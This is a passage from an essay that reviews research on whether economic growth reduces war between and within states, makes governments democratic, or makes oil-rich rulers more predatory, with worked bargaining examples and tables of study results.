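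With Laura Mayoral, Esteban and Ray later applied the same approach to ethnic divisions and found more conflict in polarized countries. In their account, polarization matters most when groups fight over something the whole winning side enjoys, such as political power or official status for its religion. When groups fight over loot that the winners must divide, small groups have an advantage because each member gets a larger share. New wealth can increase the value of the loot without reducing how much people care about who governs.

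Esteban and Ray also argued that inequality within an ethnic group makes it more dangerous. Rich members can pay for weapons and poor members will fight for low wages, whereas a group whose members are all poor or all comfortable lacks either money or recruits. John Huber and Mayoral found some evidence for this, since civil conflicts tended to be deadlier where inequality within groups was high. On this account, a boom would increase the danger if it enriched the leaders of a discontented region but left its young men without work.

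## Do rich countries fight fewer wars with one another?

Leaders who go to war with another country usually have an army already, so they don't need to recruit people away from their jobs. Ordinary people's wages therefore have less influence on wars between states than on civil wars, where they matter a lot. More depends on what leaders expect to gain, and on why they can't get it with less loss by negotiating.

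### Why states fight when a deal would be better

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) begins with the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute $100. They can divide it peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight a war in which the winner takes everything. If their chances are even, war is worth $30 to each side on average ($50 minus the $20 cost). Any peaceful split that gives each side more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. So greed or a good chance of victory can't explain a war between rational leaders unless something also prevents a deal.

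Greater wealth does not change this by itself. If the states dispute $1,000 and war costs each of them $200, both prefer any split that gives them more than $300, the same share as before. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever is in dispute. A state that wins with probability *p* and now holds a share *q* gains by fighting only if

*p*(1 − *d*) > *q*

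This condition does not depend on the size of the prize, just as permanent wealth cancels out in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of civil war. Wealth matters only if it changes the cost of war relative to the prize. If the prize grows to $1,000 and war still costs $20, only deals between $480 and $520 are acceptable, and negotiators can more easily miss them. If people become more cautious as they grow richer, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the range of acceptable deals widens.

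Hidden information can prevent a deal. If each side is sure it will win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because both have reasons to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe boasts about its army, and revealing its plans would have helped them.

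Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose two states have $100 to divide this decade and $100 in the next, and the winner of a war takes whatever has not yet been divided. War again costs each side $20. One state has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, but its rival is growing, and in ten years that chance will be 20 per cent. If it attacks now, it can expect $140 (80 per cent of $200, less the $20 cost). If it waits, its rival can offer it at most this decade's $100. In the next decade it will be too weak to demand anything, because its expected winnings from a war would only cover the cost of fighting.

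A deal that gave the declining state $150 over the two decades would suit both sides better than war. But the rival would have to pay $50 of that in the second decade, when it would have no reason to. The table shows what would change the declining state's decision.

| Situation | Most it can get from peace | Expected gain from attacking now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $100 | $140 | Attack |
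| Prize and costs ten times as large | $1,000 | $1,400 | Attack |
| War costs each side $70 | $100 | $90 | Peace |
| Victor can use only 40% of what it wins | $100 | $44 | Peace |

Fearon points out that the declining state attacks because it expects to dislike the peace its stronger rival will impose, even if it does not fear an invasion.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time, each side can expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no division of $100 can give both sides that much. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war on its own, since rivals often have the same weapons for years without fighting, but the advantage leaves less room for compromise in a crisis.

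Some disputes also seem impossible to settle by dividing what is at stake, such as which prince should inherit a throne. Fearon thinks such cases are rare, because states can usually compensate one another with money or with concessions on other issues. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell adds that even when a prize can't be divided, both sides would prefer drawing lots, with odds that match their chances in battle, to fighting, because they would avoid the losses of a war. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

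Fearon deliberately leaves out cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he considers such cases very important in practice.

### The capitalist peace

In 2007 the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests between states explain the peace that others credit to democracy. On this view, development changes what is worth fighting for. Farming and mining economies depend on land, minerals and unskilled labour, which an invader can seize. Advanced economies depend more on knowledge and finance, and can usually buy raw materials for less than it would cost to seize them.

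This is the case in the last row of the table. Wealth does not help the rising state keep its promises, but the declining state would no longer gain by attacking if a victor could use less than three quarters of what it won.

Open financial markets could also reduce the problem of hidden information. When a leader threatens war, investors may sell that country's shares and currency. A leader who accepts these losses shows more resolve than one who only makes a speech, so the other side can better judge how far to push. In *Economics and Conflict*, a review updated in 2023, Schneider (2010) says that such theories still rarely explain how business leaders influence a government's decision to fight.

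Trade has a less certain effect. It gives both countries something to lose, but it also makes them richer and therefore more valuable targets, so both may spend more on arms. Schneider reports that trade in manufactured goods deters conflict more than trade in food and raw materials. Some researchers have found that a country with many trading partners has less to lose from a quarrel with any one of them, although a later study found that this result depends heavily on the statistical model.

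### Can a conqueror exploit a modern economy?

The British writer Norman Angell argued in 1909 that conquest was no longer profitable. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) covers the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concluded that an invader ruthless enough to crush resistance and force people to collaborate can profit from an industrial society.

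Stephen Brooks replied that multinational firms have since spread production across many countries, so an invader may capture only one stage of it. Skilled workers can flee, foreign investors can leave, and a police state discourages inventors. For example, a country that seized Taiwan's chip factories intact would still need machines, materials and software from abroad.

Brooks's argument is more convincing for chips than for steel, and it weakens the case for extrapolating from Liberman's examples. But Liberman's work is a serious objection to the broader claim that industrialization made conquest unprofitable. Modern surveillance could also make repression cheaper than it was for the Nazis or the Soviets. Even an unprofitable conquest may appeal to a government that wants to deny territory to a rival or remove a hostile regime.

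### Is it capitalism or democracy?

Rich countries with open markets are usually democracies, so it is hard to tell whether capitalism or democracy explains the peace between them. According to Schneider, war between two countries is not made less likely by both being developed, but it becomes less likely as the world as a whole develops. The first finding fits poorly with the capitalist peace theory, since the effect should be strongest between two developed countries. The second is hard to interpret because much else changed as the world grew richer after 1945.

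Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, asked how strong another factor would have to be to explain the peace between democracies. For capitalism to be the real cause, it would have to be far more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. They tested the factors in Gartzke's study decade by decade. In one set of these tests, only financial openness in the 1980s was concentrated enough in democracies to explain their lower rate of militarized disputes, and only under one of the two definitions of democracy. Schneider describes the link between democracy and peace as statistically more robust than that between smoking and lung cancer.

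This is strong evidence that Gartzke's factors do not replace democracy as an explanation, but weaker evidence that democracy causes peace, because a peaceful neighbourhood may also help democracy survive. Wealth could still matter, since development could reduce war indirectly if it helps countries become or remain democratic.

### Rich countries that went to war

The rich powers that went to war in 1914 had traded heavily with one another. John Maynard Keynes wrote after the war that the internationalization of economic life had been "nearly complete". Defenders of the capitalist peace reply that heavy trade is not necessarily free trade. Schneider cites research showing that, before the war, high-tariff countries became involved in more militarized disputes than low-tariff ones. This may show that protectionism was dangerous, but a large volume of trade was still not enough to keep the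 peace.

The bargaining theory explains 1914 better. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Fearon argues that Russia could not credibly promise that, once stronger, it would show restraint in the Balkans. Bluffing made matters worse, because Russian warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Economic growth contributed to the crisis by helping Russia gain on its rivals.

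Wealth also lets countries fight farther from home. A poor country may quarrel with its neighbours, but it cannot send an army across an ocean and supply it for years, as the United States did in Vietnam and Iraq. Gartzke later argued that developed countries compete less over resources but have more conflicts over other countries' policies and regimes. Development may therefore make France less likely to invade Germany for its coal without making the United States less likely to overthrow a distant government.

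### When the wealth is oil

Oil is a good test of whether the kind of wealth matters, because a conqueror can sell captured oil without the consent of a skilled workforce. Oil revenue can also fund aggression by the ruler of an oil-rich country.

In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (2013), Caselli, Morelli and Rohner tested whether countries fight over oil they can reach. They studied 606 pairs of neighbours from 1946 to 2008, including countries separated by up to 400 miles of sea, and measured how far each country's oil lay from the other's territory. They counted a pair as hostile in any year when one country used force against the other, even if the fighting fell well short of war.

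| Where the oil is | Chance of hostility in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one far from it | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at equal middling distances | 4.1% |

When only one country had oil and the oil was very far from the border, the risk of conflict was about the same as with no oil. So oil probably didn't lead to conflict simply by paying for weapons, since oil far from the border can pay for just as many. The pattern also appeared for offshore oil, which a navy can reach.

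Caselli and colleagues compare a country's relations with its oil-rich neighbours to its relations with its oil-poor ones, so a generally aggressive government cannot explain the result. The result also held where oil was discovered only after the border was fixed. But when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, most of the effects lost statistical significance, which they attribute to the small number of new discoveries and border changes. The study also provides stronger evidence about armed clashes than about major wars, which occurred in only 0.4 per cent of the observations.

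*Petro-Aggression*, by the political scientist Jeff Colgan, examines oil as a source of aggression by the states that own it. Colgan defines a petrostate as one that earns at least 10 per cent of its national income from net oil exports. Petrostates enter militarized disputes at a rate more than 50 per cent higher than other states. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing Colgan, also reports that they are 94 per cent more likely to start wars. "Wars" is probably too strong a word, because Colgan's data on militarized disputes include threats and shows of force.

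In Colgan's account, oil's effect depends greatly on the type of government. *Petro-Aggression* reports that revolutionary governments are about 50 per cent more likely than others to start disputes if they have little oil, but about 250 per cent more likely in petrostates. Oil money may free an ambitious leader from the need to please taxpayers. Critics objected that the Iran–Iraq War produced the whole result. *Oil and War*, their exchange with Colgan, describes how they singled out eighteen observations from that war and argued that the effect of revolutionary petrostates was then no longer statistically significant. Colgan disputes this, but a global pattern that may depend on one war is a weak basis for prediction.

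Caselli and colleagues also found that, among neighbouring countries, those with oil were less likely to be the attacker, especially if their oil lay near the border. This conflicts with the idea that oil generally makes its owners aggressive. Both findings could be right if most oil producers fear losing what they have, while a few revolutionary governments use their oil income to attack others.

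### Are people in rich countries less willing to fight?

If wealth changes values as well as incentives, people in richer countries should be more reluctant to go to war. *Declining willingness to fight for one's country* (Inglehart, Puranen and Welzel, 2015) examines three decades of surveys, covering 90 per cent of the world's population, in which people said whether they would fight for their country if there were another war. As living conditions improved, people became more tolerant of diversity and more interested in choosing how to live, and fewer said they would fight. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, acceptance of divorce was three times as high in societies that offered people many opportunities, and acceptance of homosexuality ten times as high.

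In later rounds of the same surveys, willingness to fight rose again in some countries. In Germany, the share of people willing to fight fell from between 45 and 50 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s to 34 per cent in 2006, then rose to just over 50 per cent by 2018. In Slovenia it fell from 95 per cent in 1992 to 63 per cent in 2011, then rose to 80 per cent by 2017. Neither country had become poor again when willingness rose. People in richer countries still tend to be less willing to fight, but willingness is higher where there have been more armed conflicts nearby in the previous ten years. A change in values that wealth brings may therefore reverse when people feel threatened.

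The survey question also does not distinguish between invading another country and defending one's own. There would be no wars if people everywhere refused to fight, but when only one side becomes reluctant, the other can demand more. In Fearon's example, suppose one state comes to value its soldiers' lives more highly, so war costs it $40 instead of $20 and is now worth only $10 to it. War becomes less likely, but predation increases, because the state's rival can now demand almost $90 of the $100 without a fight, where previously it could get no more than $70.

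### The return of war between states

The number of conflicts between states reached a record in 2025. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine, India fought Pakistan, Thailand fought Cambodia, and Israel fought Iran. These wars count against any simple claim that countries stop fighting as the world grows richer. Russia was far from poor when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, and the European Union was its largest trading partner. Russia's leaders seem to have expected a quick victory, which fits the theory of hidden information better than any theory about incomes.

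None of these wars was between two rich market democracies, which is consistent with the narrower claim that such countries do not fight one another. But many of them are allies under American protection, so their peace with one another may not depend on wealth alone. The claim also gives little reason to expect peace between the United States and China, because China is not a democracy and each country fears what the other could demand if it pulled ahead.

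## Does economic growth make governments democratic?

Democracies very rarely fight one another, so wealth could prevent some wars if it made countries democratic. It could also protect people from their own rulers, because voters can remove a government that robs or tortures them.

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that the richer a country is, the more likely it is to keep a democratic government. His argument became the best-known statement of modernization theory, and later researchers split it into two claims. One is that growth brings dictatorships down, because an educated, urban, industrial society is too complex to run by command. The other is that dictatorships fall for many reasons, such as a lost war or the death of the dictator, but the democracies that replace them last only in rich countries. Either claim could explain why rich countries are mostly democratic,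 but the second gives little reason to expect that growth will end a dictatorship.

### How long democracies last

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) tested both claims on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. They called a country a democracy if the opposition had a real chance of winning office in an election.

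| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Chance that a democracy falls in a year | Chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Above 7,000 | 0% | 3.3% |

Democracies in the poorest group had a life expectancy of eight years. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 in 1975, or roughly $18,000 at today's American prices. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years and none collapsed, even though many of those years were recessions. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell.

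Survival alone can produce a strong link between wealth and democracy. If dictatorships give way with probability *a* each year and democracies fall with probability *d*, the share of countries that are democratic eventually settles at

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

Suppose that 2 per cent of dictatorships become democracies each year, regardless of income, while 12.5 per cent of poor democracies and 0.2 per cent of rich ones become dictatorships. In the long run, 14 per cent of poor countries and 91 per cent of rich countries would be democratic.

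Przeworski and Limongi concluded that growth sustains democracies but does not create them. Their own figures only partly support this, because dictatorships with incomes of $5,000 to $7,000 were about nine times as likely to become democracies as the poorest ones. They argued that dictatorships became more stable again above $6,000, but they had only 62 country-years of evidence at that level, including three transitions. Their argument about Taiwan is stronger. Taiwan grew rich under a dictatorship and elected its president in 1996, but a regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, for reasons unconnected with growth, has about an even chance of ending within 34 years. We can't tell from one such case whether growth contributed.

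They suggest that rich democracies survive because a party that loses an election has less to gain by fighting for a dictatorship. The winner would take everything instead of a share, but extra income is worth less to people who already have plenty. This explanation only works if the value of extra income falls quickly enough as people get richer. If people value each doubling of their income equally, the prize is as tempting in a rich country as in a poor one. The US federal guideline uses a risk aversion index of 1.4, which implies that doubling your income is worth about 60 per cent less if you are ten times as rich. The risk of dying in the fight does not shrink in the same way, so fighting becomes less attractive.

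### When researchers compare each country with itself

The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two also differ in colonial history and much else. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) therefore asked whether a country like Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. They used data on 150 countries from 1960 to 2000 and a democracy score from 0 to 1.

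Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries with one another and found that a doubling of income was associated with a democracy score about 0.05 higher five years later, after allowing for the country's previous score. When they removed all fixed differences between countries, the estimate fell to less than 0.01. The margin of error still included 0.05, so this result does not rule out an effect. A simpler version that ignored the previous score is stronger evidence against modernization theory. Its estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.04, and the margin of error reached only to about 0.10, below the original estimate. They also used past savings rates and trading partners' incomes to try to isolate changes in income that democracy had not caused. Neither method showed that higher income led to democracy.

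They did find that countries which grew faster over the past 500 years also became more democratic. They think countries took different paths at turning points such as colonization, and that some of these paths led to both prosperity and democracy. The follow-up study, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), rejected even the claim that income protects existing democracies.

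Democracy may also cause growth. In 2019 Acemoglu and three co-authors estimated that countries that become democratic are about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than they would otherwise have been. Some of the correlation between wealth and democracy is therefore probably due to democracy making countries richer.

In a 2003 reply to Przeworski and Limongi, the political scientists Carles Boix and Susan Stokes argued that data starting in 1950 began too late to show the effect of growth. Most of Western Europe had already become richer and democratic by then, so the later data contain few of the countries that fit the theory best. In 2011, Boix used data going back to the nineteenth century and again found that income predicts democratization. He found no sign that democracy predicts growth, which conflicts with the 2019 result.

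The effect may also differ between countries. Przeworski and Limongi found that, among countries that became independent after 1950, richer dictatorships were no more likely to fall than poor ones. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, 2012) also found that income had a different effect in former colonies than elsewhere. This suggests that Western Europe's history is a poor guide to how growth will affect governments in Africa or Asia.

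### Waiting for the dictator to leave

Spain's income per head quadrupled under Francisco Franco, who ruled as a dictator from 1939 until he died in 1975. Within a few years of his death, Spain had one of the highest democracy scores in the world. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, argues that growth usually works this way, making a country ready for democracy but changing its government little until the ruler leaves power.

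*Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman 2020), a review by the same author, uses data from 1820 onwards and also removes fixed differences between countries. It estimates that a tenfold rise in income makes a dictatorship more likely to adopt at least minimally competitive elections, by 1.5 percentage points over one year, 37 over ten years and 69 over twenty. The one-year increase could easily be chance. The estimates would grow over longer periods even if the yearly effect stayed the same, since 1.5 points a year would add up to nearly 30 over twenty years. The twenty-year estimate is also imprecise, and the true figure could be as low as about 30. Even that would be a large effect, so the failure to find one over five years is weak evidence that growth makes no difference over a generation.

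The evidence on leaders is suggestive but rests on few cases. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income rose above $6,000 a head in 1990 dollars. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic in the decade after the dictator left. The average gain across all 21 was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for dictatorships in general. But one of the 16 is Germany after Hitler, where the Allies imposed the change, and four belonged to the Soviet bloc, which collapsed together. Another of the 16 is Syria, which gained two points in the decade after Hafez al-Assad died and was in a civil war soon afterward.

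Treisman also finds that fast growth helps rulers stay in power, because it pleases the public and raises government revenue. Indonesia's income tripled under Suharto, and his position looked secure in 1996, but protesters forced him out in 1998 after a financial crisis. Fast growth can therefore keep a dictator in power for years while making it harder for him to hand his regime to a successor.

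### Why growth might favour democracy

Peasants who lived far apart found it hard to organize against their rulers. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could form unions and go on strike. Governments that needed mass armies had another reason to give these workers the vote. Some scholars think this account exaggerates the role of workers, who often went on strike for better pay rather than political rights.

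Growth also creates demand for schools. British industrialists lobbied for public education when new machines required skilled workers, and the share of ten-year-olds at school in the United Kingdom rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. People who can read and write can more easily organize and follow what the government is doing. The economists Fabrice Murtin and Romain Wacziarg attribute half of the worldwide rise in democracy between 1870 and 2000 to primary education. But a government can also use schools to protect its hold on power. A new curriculum in China in the 2000s made students more sceptical of "unconstrained democracy".

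The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel put more weight on values. In their account, factory work accustoms people to rules and officials, which is compatible with dictatorship. Later, as more people work in jobs that require judgement and creativity, they come to value free choice and want a say in government. Inglehart and Welzel found that in recent decades values had often changed before the regime did. This supports their view that changing values lead to democracy, although growth could have caused both changes.

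The need for tax revenue gives rulers a self-interested reason to share power. A king can tax land without the owner's consent because the owner can't hide it or take it abroad. But a banker can move money to another country, and an engineer can emigrate, so rulers who want revenue from such people may have to offer them some control over how the state spends it.

### Democracy as a way to prevent revolution

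Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a concession to people who might otherwise revolt. In their account, rulers can't simply pay people to go home because they face a commitment problem: they can't credibly promise to keep paying. Citizens can organize a revolt only at rare moments, such as during a war or a slump, and rulers have no reason to continue the payments once the moment has passed. Rulers give people the vote instead because it is harder to take back.

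Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which rulers take 60 and citizens get 40. Citizens can revolt this year but won't have another chance for ten years. A revolution would succeed but would destroy so much that citizens would get only 55 a year afterwards. If they had the vote, they would tax the rulers and get 60.

| What happens | Citizens' income over ten years | Rulers' income over ten years |
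|---|---|---|
| Rulers hand over everything this year, then stop | 460 | 540 |
| Revolution | 550 | 0 |
| Rulers grant the vote | 600 | 400 |
| Rulers crush the revolt | 400 | 600 minus the cost of repression |

Giving citizens the vote prevents a revolution, but even the largest possible one-year payment does not. If citizens could revolt in any year, rulers could keep their power by paying slightly more than 55 every year, and would have almost 450 left. A permanent threat of revolution may therefore lead to a welfare state without democracy.

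Rulers in this example would lose 200 by granting the vote, so they will grant it only if repression would cost them more than that. If the country becomes twice as rich, they would lose 400. Their choice stays the same if the cost of repression also doubles, but repression becomes more attractive if that cost doesn't change. In this account, growth leads to democracy only if it makes people harder or more expensive to repress. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute revolts to sudden shocks, not to development.

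Treisman doubts that fear of redistribution explains much. Dictatorships have seized and redistributed land more often than democracies have, and the vote alone did not lead Western countries to tax the rich more heavily. In a separate study of past democratizations, Treisman found that about two thirds happened because the ruler made a mistake, such as starting a war and losing it. These are good objections to the idea that rulers calmly weigh the options in the table, but weaker objections to the idea that rulers give way when they can no longer rely on force.

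Several of these mechanisms depend on people's labour being valuable. Strikes work only if employers need workers, conscripts can bargain only if the army needs soldiers, and skilled people can threaten to leave only if the state needs their skills. Bankers could still threaten to move money abroad in an economy with few workers, but this would give influence only to owners of capital. Education and values depend on labour less directly. A rich country could go on teaching people to think for themselves after employers stopped needing it, though the government would have less reason to pay for it. Revolt depends more on numbers than on work, but killing or imprisoning strikers deprives a country of what they produce, and soldiers may refuse to shoot their neighbours. Both obstacles to repression would shrink if machines did most of the work and the policing.

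### Are rich democracies still safe?

The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate every country's elections, courts, parliament and civil liberties, and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995. When countries are weighted by population, which gives large ones such as India more influence, the average has fallen to its 1978 level. Over the past ten years, the use of torture has become substantially worse in 33 countries.

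When Nord and colleagues weight countries by the size of their economies, the average democracy score falls by more than 36 per cent from its peak in 2000, to its lowest level in over 50 years. This means that dictatorships now control far more of the world's wealth than in 2000, but not that growth has made countries less free. China's share of the world economy has risen enormously since 2000, which lowers the weighted average even if no country's politics change.

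Przeworski and Limongi's threshold, Argentina's income per person in 1975, no longer holds. By V-Dem's classification, Hungary stopped being a democracy in 2018, when its income per person was roughly twice the threshold. Mexico, also above the threshold, stopped being one in 2024, though Nord and colleagues regard it as a borderline case. In Thailand, the army overthrew an elected government in 2014, when the country was at about the threshold.

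Democracy failed differently in Hungary and Mexico than in Argentina. Argentina's army seized power in 1976. Viktor Orbán won an election in Hungary in 2010, then gradually weakened the courts and the press and made later elections less fair. Przeworski and Limongi relied on observable facts, such as whether a ruling party had ever lost an election, and might not have counted this as a breakdown. V-Dem's ratings capture such gradual changes, but they depend on the opinions of experts, who may have become more pessimistic. The classification also stops at the end of 2025, before Hungary's election in April 2026.

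The United States is the richest large democracy, and its score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Hungary took about four years to fall that far under Orbán. Nord and colleagues attribute the US decline mainly to President Trump concentrating power in the presidency and to Congress no longer checking it. They still class the country as a democracy because its 2024 elections were free and fair, but no longer as a liberal democracy.

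Wealth still seems to offer good protection against a coup. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, but the attempt failed, and V-Dem still classifies every country in Western Europe and North America as a democracy. This fits the theory that rich democracies survive because anyone trying to seize power would risk a civil war that destroys wealth. That risk does not deter an elected leader who replaces judges one at a time, because he does not have to fight anyone.

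### Singapore and China

Singapore is the hardest case for modernization theory. Przeworski and Limongi's model gave it a 99 per cent chance of being a democracy, based on its income in 1990. It was a dictatorship by their definition, and V-Dem still classes it as an autocracy. Treisman found that it was the only country with an income above about $25,000 a head, in 2011 dollars, that had been neither a democracy nor a dictatorship with huge oil revenues. Singapore is a city-state with fewer people than London, so it is a small exception to a general tendency, but it shows that a government can educate its people and enrich the country through trade and skilled work without giving up control.

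China matters far more, but so far it is weaker evidence about the theory. In 2016 its income was below $15,000 on the same scale, a level at which dictatorship was still common. It has grown richer since, but V-Dem still places it among the most repressive autocracies. This is consistent with Treisman's theory, under which growth should have its effect only after Xi Jinping, who has ruled since 2012, leaves power. That makes the theory hard to test while he stays. If it is right, China should become freer within a decade or two of his departure. In Singapore, however, the same party has governed through three changes of prime minister, the first in 1990, when the country was already rich.

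## When has wealth made rulers more predatory?

Treisman found that every very rich dictatorship except Singapore had huge oil revenues. Saudi Arabia and Qatar became rich while their royal families kept power. Nigeria also exports a lot of oil, but most of its people stayed poor while officials stole billions. Many political scientists see such cases as part of a pattern called the resource curse, in which income from oil or minerals tends to make a country worse governed.

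### How oil frees a ruler from taxpayers

A rentier state gets most of its income from abroad, and few of its citizens help to produce that income. Oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several other states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used case studies to describe how such income could keep a dictator in power.

English and French kings had to bargain with representative assemblies because they needed tax money from their subjects. A ruler with oil can tax people lightly or not at all, so they have less reason to ask how he spends the money and less power to make him answer. If half the taxpayers refuse to pay, a government that gets 90% of its budget from taxes loses 45% of that budget, while one that gets 10% from taxes loses only 5%.

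The ruler can then buy support with public jobs, subsidies and contracts. Groups that might have organized against him come to depend on him. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to the old merchant families once they had oil. He can also pay for soldiers and secret police to use against people he cannot buy. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Such a ruler needs little consent from anyone, which is why Drago and Laine take rentier states as their model for an economy run by AI.

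Oil may also fail to bring the schooling and skilled work through which other growth seems to favour democracy.

Critics of the argument about taxes include the political scientist John Waterbury, who wrote that heavy taxation in the Middle East had often provoked revolts but had not led to demands for democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that gives the argument some support. A "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor their officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not. But closer monitoring of village officials is only limited evidence that taxation helps bring down dictators.

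### Does oil keep dictators in power?

In the 2001 study, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. The estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent when Ross allowed for how much the government relied on personal and corporate taxes, by 7 per cent when he allowed for government spending, and by 6 per cent when he allowed for military spending. These measures were crude, and they left most of the effect unexplained.

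Some of the pattern was also regional. When Ross added separate controls for sub-Saharan Africa and the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. A more serious weakness, reported in a footnote, is that oil no longer had a significant effect when Ross controlled for all fixed differences between countries.

Oil states might have stayed undemocratic because of something lasting in their history rather than their oil. To account for this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries back as far as 1800 to see whether they became less democratic as their resource income grew. It found no such tendency. It also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that in 45 of them, resources had either helped or made no difference.

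Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. They pointed out that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil, because no country produced $100 of it per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person.

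Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil states one at a time. Many oil states became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy. The objection is sound because we need to know what would have happened without oil, and the other countries are the best available guide.

Their explanation for the timing is less certain. The result holds if the change came in any year from 1982 to 1990, and the Cold War was ending by 1990. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) raises the possibility that dictators without oil fell because they lost a superpower's support, while those with oil could fund themselves. Under either explanation, oil would have mattered because the ruler controlled the income.

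Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall. The association was more than trivial, but it varied between regions and depended on a country's institutions. Combining studies cannot remove a bias they share, and researchers still disagree. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and civil rights. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that, after their oil discoveries peaked, countries were on average 8 per cent less democratic than they would otherwise have been. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, did not change significantly.

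Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say researchers still disagree about whether the political resource curse exists. They report substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule, but much weaker evidence that oil destroys democracies. Morrison, in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, found that non-tax income made both dictatorships and democracies more stable. Dictatorships spent more of it on social programmes, while democracies used it to tax their elites less.

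According to *Oil and autocratic regime survival*, oil protects dictators by making it less likely that a rival group will replace them with another dictatorship. It also increases military spending, which may discourage coups. Oil may not be what prevents dictatorships from becoming democracies.

### Does oil income lead to more theft?

Evidence on corruption is a better test of predation than how long dictators stay in power, because a dictator who stays longer does not necessarily steal more. In one study that Ross reviews, transfers of money to banks in tax havens rose when oil and gas income rose in autocracies, but not in democracies.

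Elections do not always prevent theft, however. In Brazil, where the federal government audits towns at random, a 10 per cent increase in windfall transfers to a town went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found. Better-funded mayors also won re-election more often, against less educated opponents. Like oil money, these transfers reached mayors without local people paying for them. Another study found that Brazilian towns with more oil revenue reported higher spending on public services, yet much of the money went missing.

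Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. When some researchers account for the higher incomes that oil brings, they find that it no longer seems to harm most government institutions. The Brazilian studies are better evidence because they compare towns under the same national laws.

Oil states also spend heavily on arms. *Oil, Arms, and Corruption* (Perlo-Freeman 2015) lists 20 countries that spent more than 4 per cent of national income on their armed forces in 2014. Thirteen had oil, and only three were functioning democracies. But 14 were at war or had been recently, so they had reasons other than repression to spend this much.

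### Producers and grabbers

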